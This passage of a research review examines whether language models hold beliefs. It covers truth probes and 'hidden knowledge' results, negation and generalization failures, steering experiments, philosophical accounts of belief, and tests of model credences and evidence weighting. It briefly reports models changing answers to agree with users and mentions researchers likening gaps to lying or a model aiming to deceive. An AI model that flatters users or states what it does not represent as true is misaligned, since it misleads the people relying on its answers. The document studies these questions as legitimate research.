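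Even with a short list of candidates, the harder part of the problem would remain, which is identifying the model's own view. Asking whether cats are mammals wouldn't help, because the answer is the same from most points of view. A researcher would need questions on which the model's view differs from all the others, and would have to learn the model's view on those questions by some other means. The rule about negation can't reveal it, because every candidate on the list satisfies that rule.

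## Answers a model represents but does not give

Probes trained on labeled examples are simpler and usually more accurate than contrast-consistent search, which looks for truth in a model's activations without using labels. Some researchers have used these probes to argue that models represent correct answers they don't give.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, so the right answer is Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and none of 1,000 sampled answers was "Volvo Buses". But a probe that the researchers had trained on other questions scored "Volvo Buses" higher than any other answer.

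Sometimes a probe trained on a model's activations scores a correct answer highest, even though the model seldom or never produces that answer. The model may hold information that its output doesn't use. But the probe may have learned the task from the labels it was trained on, or its score and the model's output probability may measure different things.

### Early probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as animals, cities and inventions. They trained small neural networks, called probes, on OPT-6.7B's activations for five topics and tested them on the sixth, so that a probe couldn't succeed by memorising facts. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on the larger LLaMA 30B. On the five topics that didn't overlap with the training data, their probes classified 69% to 83% of statements correctly.

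Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with the outputs of two base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the researchers checked which of the two got the higher score. These are the accuracies for GPT-J, in percent:

| Questions | Output probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8 | 62.5 |
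| Science exam questions | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| Factual claims | 50.4 | 71.0 |

Earlier researchers had likened such gaps to lying. Liu and colleagues instead sorted the disagreements by confidence and found that in most of them, either the probe or the output was unsure. In some cases, the output was confidently wrong while the probe was close to 50%. In others, the probe and the output were good at different questions. A weighted average of the two scores raised accuracy on the science questions to 90.5%, so the output must have contained some information that the probe lacked.

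Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output was confidently wrong were common only for the factual claims. The probe also made many errors on these claims, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt might have changed the results.

The comparison also favoured the probes, because they were trained on many labelled examples and the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the factual claims, but lost by 1.7 on the yes-or-no questions. Much of a probe's advantage can therefore come from training on the task.

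Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, examined the activations at the tokens that state the answer. They reported that models sometimes encode the right answer while generating a wrong one, and they used a probe to pick the best of 30 sampled answers. Gekhman and colleagues regard such findings as only hints of hidden knowledge, because a probe that classifies answers one at a time may only detect uncertainty. If a model is right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones, a probe that detects only difficulty will classify most answers correctly, but it can't identify the better of two answers to the same question.

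### Ranking a thousand answers

Gekhman and colleagues therefore compare answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to some way of scoring answers, as

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

A model has hidden knowledge, by their definition, if a score that uses its activations gives a clearly higher average K than every score based on its token probabilities. For the Volvo question there were two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

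| Answer | String probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers, and another language model marked each one right or wrong. The reference answer was missing from the collected answers for 64% of questions, and in those cases they added it.

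The researchers trained the linear probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. They paired each question with the model's right answer and a wrong answer it had produced at a higher temperature. Every question appeared once with each label, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising hard questions. The researchers also removed facts that overlapped between the training and test questions, since a training question about whom Anna married could reveal the answer to a test question about her husband.

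The probe had a higher average K than the string probability, the length-adjusted string probability and P(True) for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best of these three scores, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best of the three, so the models could often recognise a right answer that they were unlikely to write. However, the definition requires the probe to beat every possible score based on token probabilities, and a better score than these three might narrow the gap.

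For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. If an answer had a probability of 0.003, a thousand samples would miss it only about 5% of the time, so the model must generally give these answers very low probabilities.

This also limits what a probe can do for users. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of questions, and letting the probe choose among the samples raised this to 23.7%. When the reference answer was always among the candidates, the probe chose correctly 32.0% of the time.

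A high K doesn't mean the probe classifies the right answer as true. The probe scored the right answer, "Volvo Buses", above the other candidates, but gave it only 0.465, which is below one half.

Second, the probe may partly have learned what a reference answer looks like. The right answers in its training data matched the reference wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from sampling at temperature 2, which makes odd wordings more likely. The answers the researchers added by hand also used the reference wording. A baseline that scored only the candidates' text would show how much this contributed.

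### Should the two rankings agree?

Wagner and Abend also object to comparing probe scores with output probabilities, because choosing an answer differs from estimating how likely it is to be correct. They cite Liu and colleagues as an example of this comparison. If a probe gives the best guess a score of 0.6 and the model outputs it with a probability of 0.99, the two numbers do not necessarily conflict.

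This is a good explanation of disagreements in which the output is confident and the probe is unsure, although GPT2-XL and GPT-J are base models, not trained with rewards for right answers. It doesn't explain why the probes were more accurate. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy only by checking which of two answers scored higher, and a model that chooses well should rank the two answers in the same order as a good estimate would.

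Wagner and Abend's objection also fails against Gekhman and colleagues' most striking result. If a model had the information that "Volvo Buses" was the best candidate, and its output always gave the best guess, it would say "Volvo Buses" nearly every time. The model never gave that answer in a thousand samples.

But the objection does apply to some of the 40% gap in average K, which counts all the pairs. A perfect chooser gives almost no probability to anything except its best guess, so the order of the remaining answers means little. It also need not spread its probability over several wordings of the same answer. If it outputs "Volvo" every time, "Volvo Buses" will have a probability near zero and can rank below wrong answers by chance.

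P(True) avoids the problem of wording by scoring each candidate separately. But a perfect chooser would answer "True" for every candidate that is more likely right than wrong and "False" for the rest, which would produce ties. In the Volvo example, "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both scored 0.980. The questions on which the right answer was never sampled are therefore better evidence of unused information than the average gap.

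### A misplaced threshold

Sometimes the information missing from a model's answer is in its output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. They used 600 valid conclusions and 600 invalid ones, each made by changing one thing in a valid conclusion. The model answered "YES" all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from its training data.

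Villuri and colleagues then subtracted the logit of "NO" from the logit of "YES". This difference, which requires no probe, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. It was usually larger for valid conclusions but always above zero, so the model always output "YES". For example, if the difference is 5 for a valid conclusion and 3 for an invalid one, a threshold of 4 separates them but a threshold of 0 accepts both.

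Moving the threshold to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because they shifted the logit difference towards zero. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.01 higher than that of the logit difference.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their experiment supports this for yes-or-no judgments by fairly small models. The same explanation can't account for Gekhman and colleagues' results, because K depends only on how a question's answers are ranked, and subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking.

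Some information was still missing from the logits. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 questions incorrectly, and a probe trained on other logical structures answered 63% of those questions correctly.

### Negated statements

A probe that reads truth should give a low score to the negation of a true statement. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this on LLaMA 30B by negating some of Azaria and Mitchell's statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracies, in percent, over the three layers they tested:

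| Topic | Original statements | Negations, after training on other topics without negations | Negations, after training on the original statements and negations from the other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 | 37–41 | 53–60 |
| Companies | 72–77 | 43–56 | 57–63 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about half the time. Five of the six probes trained without negations did worse than that. This would happen if a probe detected whether the earth, the sun and orbiting go together but ignored the "not". Even the probes trained on the original version of each statement and on negations from another topic did only slightly better than chance.

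More training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think there is a more basic one. The true statements that researchers can label reliably also tend to be widely believed, easy to check online and written in the style of an encyclopedia. A probe that detects one of these features instead of truth would do well on the same tests.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failure on negated statements to the language models. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four topics for Llama 3.1 8B, five for the 70B base model, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could succeed by doing barely better than chance.

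A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they scored nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, so an early layer can't explain their result. The older model is a more likely cause.

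### New topics and harder questions

A probe that works on negations may still fail on other tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task generally failed on others in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The exception was three sets of factual questions, where probes trained on one set worked on the other two.

Poulis and colleagues found that probes can generalize poorly even within a single topic. Their models had to judge statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on these five-city statements had an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contained information about the answer. A probe trained on lists of two cities got only 0.57 on lists of five. Probes for arithmetic also got much worse when the sums had more steps. Adding a question such as "Is the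 following correct?" to the prompt changed the direction that the probe found, sometimes almost by a right angle.

Larger models may have more general representations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but they did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user.

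A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every kind, including those answers. So when a probe trained on one topic fails to transfer, the model may still have a general truth direction that the training didn't find. But Ying and colleagues acknowledge that a general probe may also be a mixture of several narrower features.

### Ruling out what the probe has learned by itself

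A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels on 4,000 examples perfectly, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training data shows nothing about what the model represents. One control is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and test it on new examples, where it should do no better than chance. When Villuri and colleagues shuffled the labels within each logical structure, the results matched the real probe's at most once in a thousand tries.

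Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. Their four kinds of probe then had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. The probes' success therefore depended on something the model had learned and couldn't have come from the words alone.

Neither control rules out superficial clues. Right answers may be longer than wrong ones, for example, and shuffling the labels removes that pattern as well as any connection to truth. Villuri and colleagues therefore also compared probes with a classifier that used only ten features of the text, such as its length and format. When Qwen3-4B wrote its own conclusions, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Many wrong conclusions were fragments, which a classifier can detect from the text alone.

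Simple features of the text can also match a probe at choosing among sampled answers. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe picked a correct answer for 34 of 39 questions, compared with 23 expected from random choice. A selector that used only simple features, such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line, picked a correct answer for 35. On a second set of 32 questions, the probe got 27 right and the simple selector 24, a difference too small to show which was better.

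Testing a probe on new topics shows that it has not just memorised facts, but it could still be detecting whether a claim is widely believed rather than whether it is true. A stricter test removes the information the model would need to work out the answer. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from a logic task, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of its success came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. When the invalid conclusion differed only in who did what to whom, removing the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, so in that case the probe must have depended mainly on the premises.

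They also built a task without such clues, in which an ant moves around a grid and the model has to judge whether a statement about the ant's final position is true. Every false position was the true end of some other path. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.5. Probes that were also given the moves reached 0.704 on paths of two or three moves and only 0.581 on longer ones, which suggests that the method doesn't find a large gap when the model can't do the task.

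### Changing the answer

Even a probe that passes these tests may read information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not his opinion. Researchers can test whether the model uses this information by changing its activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether its answers change.

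Ying and colleagues tested steering in Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand factual questions. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the ratio by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The effects were smallest when the model initially preferred the wrong answer, which is when hidden knowledge would have been most useful.

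*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects from strengthening the representation of a particular answer. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions containing a false suggestion, for example that Fiat made a car actually made by Nissan. The models reasoned before answering, and strengthening one of the two candidate answers in their activations steered the final answer to it in 67% to 85% of cases.

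These representations clearly affect what the models say. But strengthening "Fiat" until the model answers "Fiat" doesn't show that the model represents this answer as true. The researchers changed how prominent an answer was in the activations, whereas a truth probe is supposed to identify the right answer.

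## What it takes for a language model to have a belief

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as any representation of a concept that emerges in a model's activations in response to the input. When they strengthened the representation of "Fiat" and the model answered "Fiat", they described this as a belief driving an action. If a prompt says that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, then by this definition "Paris" and "New York" can both be beliefs, and they compete until the model answers. But a person who thinks of New York while answering "Paris" doesn't believe that New York is the capital. Whether language models have beliefs depends partly on what a belief is, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted.

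### Representation, prediction and denial

According to representationalism, a view defended by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia has an internal representation with that content, and it guides what they say and do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes an estimate that most contemporary philosophers of mind probably hold some version of this view. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, apply it to language models by looking for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false and that the model uses when generating text.

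The best objection to requiring an internal representation is that people have always attributed beliefs to each other without looking inside anyone's head. If a machine behaved in every way like someone who believes that Canberra is the capital, it would be odd to deny that it had the belief because nobody could find a vector representing it. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. They look inside language models because the behavioural evidence is poorer than it is for people. An economist can encourage honest answers by paying people for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

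Interpretationism starts from behaviour instead. According to Goldstein and Lederman's 2025 definition, which Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. This condition may be too easy to satisfy. For example, we can predict a thermometer perfectly by assuming that it believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to display the temperature. As *AI Wellbeing* explains, some interpretationists therefore add background conditions, but then they have to say which ones, and whether language models meet them.

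Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids part of this dispute by using the term "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this approach leaves out experience. But having a belief may not require experience, and Keeling and Street point out that one can consistently accept that language models have credences while denying that they feel anything.

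Others deny that the term applies at all. Levinstein and Herrmann quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argued in 2022 that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which. He allows that it contains knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does. Saying that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda is a figure of speech. Bender and colleagues similarly called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that combines words without reference to their meaning. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* makes the related argument that these models lack the intentions their words would need to have a literal meaning.

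The main reply to Shanahan and Bender is that a model trained only to predict text may still track the truth, because doing so can improve its predictions. This shows that a text predictor could have beliefs, but not that any existing model does. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that they have not fully answered the worry that language models lack a model of the world.

A language model's use of new names is a problem for the comparison with an encyclopedia. *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the view that language models, like libraries and photocopiers, only pass on content that people created. Suppose a user describes a fault in a program, and the model names it "the Tuesday bug" and keeps using the name correctly. Nobody had used the name for this fault before, so its reference can't come from earlier human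 text. Lederman and Mahowald defend the library view up to this point, but argue that it can't explain cases like this.

One can also ask for both kinds of evidence, as Goldstein and Levinstein do in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, which examines internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

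Accuracy means that what a probe reads from the representation is mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Levinstein and Herrmann tested contrast-consistent search on LLaMA 30B, using simple statements and their negations, and the probes failed this requirement. They followed the rule about negation almost perfectly, with total losses between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In the last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to negated ones, although only about half of each group were true.

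Accuracy is a controversial requirement, because people can have false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it with an idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson. To interpret a speaker of an unknown language, we have to assume that most of what they say about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, is true. Herrmann and Levinstein also consider requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but reject this as too hard to test. They concede that this alternative might suit models trained on specially selected text. A model trained only on books by flat-Earthers could fail the accuracy requirement and still seem to have beliefs.

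Coherence means that a statement and its negation should get opposite scores, and two ways of saying the same thing should get the same score. The method should also work for combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A representation fails this condition if it marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "The dog is to the left of the cup" as false, because nobody could then say where the model believes the cup is.

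Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation works across subjects. A representation isn't uniform if it separates true statements from false ones about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities, or if a high score means "true" in geography and "false" in arithmetic. Probes that work on one task but not on others are some evidence that a representation isn't uniform. But Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, which depends on the tools researchers have. A model that tracked the truth differently in each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't find them all with one simple probe.

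The use condition requires the model to rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to work out what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. A researcher then changes the activations so that the probe classifies "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the representation. If it still recommends the umbrella exactly as before, the representation fails this condition, however accurate the probe is.

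Use is the hardest condition to test in general, because how a model uses a belief depends on what else drives its behaviour. A model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both benefit from true beliefs, but they would write different things.

Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions don't cover how beliefs should change over time, including whether they must respond to new evidence in any particular way. This omission matters in later experiments.

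### Credences

A representation that met all four conditions might still only sort statements into true and false, while a credence also has a degree. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that contrast-consistent search can't measure that degree, because its confidence loss pushes scores towards 0 and 1 regardless of the model's uncertainty.

Keeling and Street ask three separate questions about claims such as "the model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*": whether researchers mean them literally, whether such credences exist, and whether current methods could detect them.

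They think researchers usually mean these claims literally. The claims are about films and capitals, not which token comes next, so they can't be shorthand for token probabilities. The claims also aren't only about numbers that developers find useful. Researchers say they want honest models, and some warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if those researchers think the model's own confidence is something different from the numbers it produces.

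Keeling and Street find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have credences, which they take to be mental states that, together with desires, cause behaviour. Credences might explain why a language model can navigate a simulated space from text descriptions, but so might statistical patterns in language. Successful truth probes show that a model's activations contain information about truth, but this information could also come from a desire-like state, if that state happened to correlate with what is true.

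Their doubts about current methods are the most relevant to token probabilities. To get from tokens to a credence, one needs a rule, and each simple rule runs into trouble. Suppose someone asks a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it gives these probabilities to the next token:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 |
| Sure | 0.10 |
| No | 0.10 |
| Probably | 0.12 |
| Unsure | 0.05 |
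| Irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle" | 0.03 |

Taking the probability of "Yes" alone gives a credence of 0.60, but that leaves out "Sure", which means the same thing. Adding the two gives 0.70, but the credences that he did and didn't direct the film then sum to only 0.80 instead of 1. Dividing 0.70 by 0.80 corrects this and gives 0.875. However, this calculation discards "Probably" and "Unsure", which express an attitude to the question, along with "triangle", which doesn't. There is no obvious way to turn a 12% chance of writing "Probably" into part of a credence. Rephrasing the question also changes the numbers.

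Counting how often a model repeats an answer can measure its sampling settings rather than its credence. If a developer sets the cutoff for nucleus sampling low enough, the model gives the same answer every time, whatever its credence might be. Keeling and Street suggest sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1, but say there is still no reason to expect the counts to match a credence. They also reject stated percentages as a direct measure, because the model samples them, so the one a user sees depends partly on chance.

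That last objection is weaker than it looks. A bathroom scale that is often off by a kilogram still measures weight, and several readings together can be quite precise. The same could be true of a language model's answers if they all depend on one underlying quantity.

### Sixteen prompts and one hidden number

Smolin and Wilder tested this in nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, using 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the game cases, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the scientific cases, it read about a survey experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average response.

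For each case, the researchers gave the model 16 different prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. The other twelve told the model when to say yes, using three framings that should lead to the same choice:

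- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Missing a case is four times as costly as screening a healthy patient.
- A bet wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

Each framing came in four versions, with thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

The researchers then fitted one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, to each case. They assumed that the probability the model states is equal to z on average, and that its decisions follow

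ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z))

Here α and β are fixed for each prompt, and β must be positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. If β is 2 and the model says "yes" half the time when z is 0.2, it will say "yes" 16% of the time when z is 0.1 and 88% when z is 0.4. Without such a restriction, any set of answers would pass the test, because a single number with enough decimal places can encode them all.

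The researchers fitted these formulas on some of the cases and tested them on others. They estimated z from the three likelihood answers alone to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated it from the decisions alone to predict the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Scores broadly rose with general capability, and less capable models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not improve the predictions.

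For the strongest models, the formulas also worked on framings and domains that the researchers had left out of the fitting. The AUROC was close to 1, and the predictions explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. For the weaker models, predictions on the left-out framings and domains were significantly less accurate than the original ones.

A single stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other answers together. In the best models, it recovered over 90% of the other answers' predictive performance above chance. For instance, if chance is 0.50, the other answers together score 0.90, and the stated probability alone scores 0.88, the share is 0.38/0.40, or 95%. A stated probability can therefore be a good guide to what a model will do, but it isn't necessarily calibrated.

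Weak models were much more sensitive to framing. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one. The strongest models largely lacked these effects, and their thresholds were also closest to those in the instructions. Even in the weaker models, a higher z generally made "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

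For an interpretationist, this is strong evidence that the most capable models have beliefs, at least about questions like these. But a spreadsheet that calculated a patient's risk of kidney disease and compared it with a threshold would do just as well on the medical cases, and few people would say it believes anything. The case for the language models is stronger because the same hidden-number formula worked for patients, games and survey experiments. Still, Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and deny that they are evidence of belief.

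The prompts also told the models to reason before answering. A model could write "the risk is about 15%" and then compare that figure with the threshold in the instructions. This would make its answers consistent, but the consistency might depend on writing the number down.

### Incoherent probabilities and actions

Other researchers have found less consistency. Smolin and Wilder cite Zhu and Griffiths (2024) and Chen and colleagues (2026), who found models whose probability judgments break the rules of probability, and Pal and colleagues (2025), who found models whose stated beliefs don't match their actions. For example, suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60% and is offered a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. The expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so if the model's only goal is to maximize points, refusing the bet would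 not match its stated belief.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes a common argument that when such failures show that a model's humanlike behaviour breaks down under small changes, we lose a reason to think it has a mind. Smolin and Wilder reply that people show the same inconsistencies, and we still find it useful to attribute beliefs to them. This reply is fair when the inconsistencies are small, but a system could be so inconsistent that no set of beliefs would predict its behaviour. Their scores measure how close a model comes to that point, and by that measure the weakest models are much worse candidates for belief than the strongest.

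Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether a language model's confidence responds to evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions together with passages that supported the right answer, contradicted it or were irrelevant. On science questions, supporting passages raised GPT-4o's average stated confidence from 0.925 to 0.986. Irrelevant passages should have made no difference but lowered it to 0.861, while passages that contradicted the right answer lowered it only to 0.875. On mathematics problems, misleading explanations raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93, although it then got only 2% of the answers right.

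The result for mathematics may not violate Bayes' rule. The rule concerns confidence in one fixed answer, but Kim and colleagues averaged the confidence in whatever answer the model gave. GPT-3.5 may have switched to the answer that the explanation supported, as a person who trusted the explanation would. GPT-4o's reaction to irrelevant passages is harder to reconcile with the rule, because its accuracy hardly changed (73% without a passage and 70% with one). Both models are now old, and Smolin and Wilder found large differences between weak and strong models.

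### The weight of evidence behind a prediction

Two equal predictions can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, therefore distinguish a belief's content, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is how many new observations it is worth. Suppose an ideal observer starts with no opinion about how biased a coin is and then sees k heads in n tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is

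(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The predicted probability of heads is 0.5 both after one head in two tosses and after 20 heads in 40. If the next toss is heads, the prediction rises to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second.

Li and colleagues gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 tosses. The model saw either a record of every toss or a summary of how many were heads and how many tails. The two contain the same evidence about the coin. The researchers then added 16 new tosses and calculated the weight of the original evidence as

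w = 16 × a / S

where a is how strongly the final estimate depends on the share of heads in the old tosses, and S is how strongly it depends on the share in the new ones. For the ideal observer, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64. The researchers asked either for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or for the probability of heads on the next toss. These are the weights for five of the models, all of which should be 64:

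| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. In six of the nine models, the researchers also took records and summaries that had led to nearly the same estimate and added the same 16 tosses to both. In five of the six, the estimates moved apart, one moving 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. A user who saw only the original estimates would have had no warning of this.

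In small models, even the content of the apparent belief depended on how the researchers measured it. When Llama 3.1 8B had seen a record of 64 coin tosses, the token probability of heads as the next outcome followed the record closely, but the estimate the model gave when asked hardly did. When the prompt instead stated the coin's probability of heads, the estimate followed that figure and the token probability did not. Li and colleagues conclude that the smaller models have, at best, a separate degree of belief for each way of asking.

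One proposed explanation is that the models store an answer without a count of the evidence behind it, and estimate the weight of that evidence again from the text each time. Tests with written reasoning support this explanation. When three of the models wrote out the counts before answering, they gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were presented as a summary or as a record. They followed the written count even when it was wrong. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

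Steering gave a similar result in two models with 8 billion parameters. Adding a vector to the activations changed the prediction, but after 16 new tosses at most 12% of the change remained in one model and 24% in the other. When the models had seen real tosses instead, 42% to 43% of the effect remained. The steered prediction survived a neutral passage of the same length, so the new evidence removed it, not the additional text. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the steered prediction lasted about as well as one based on real tosses. Changing a model's answer by steering therefore does not necessarily give it a lasting belief.

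None of this contradicts Smolin and Wilder, because their models reasoned before answering and never received new evidence about a case. But their hidden number measures only the content of a belief. We can't tell from a z of 0.55 whether it would take one observation or a hundred to change the model's belief.

People also misjudge the weight of evidence. Griffin and Tversky found in 1992 that human confidence depends more on how striking the evidence is than on how much of it there is. Giving evidence the wrong weight therefore doesn't rule out belief. A bigger problem is that the weight can differ severalfold between two questions that should have the same answer, as it did for the summary in Qwen3-32B. We can say what such a model predicts, but there may be no fact about how firmly it believes it.

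### Whose belief would it be?

If a language model has beliefs, we can ask who or what holds them. The same weights serve many users at once, and the model may conclude in one conversation that Jamie is probably the werewolf and in another that Jamie isn't. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several answers.

Chalmers argues that the model itself, defined by its weights, is not what has the beliefs, because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one step of a conversation may run in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can work on many conversations at once.

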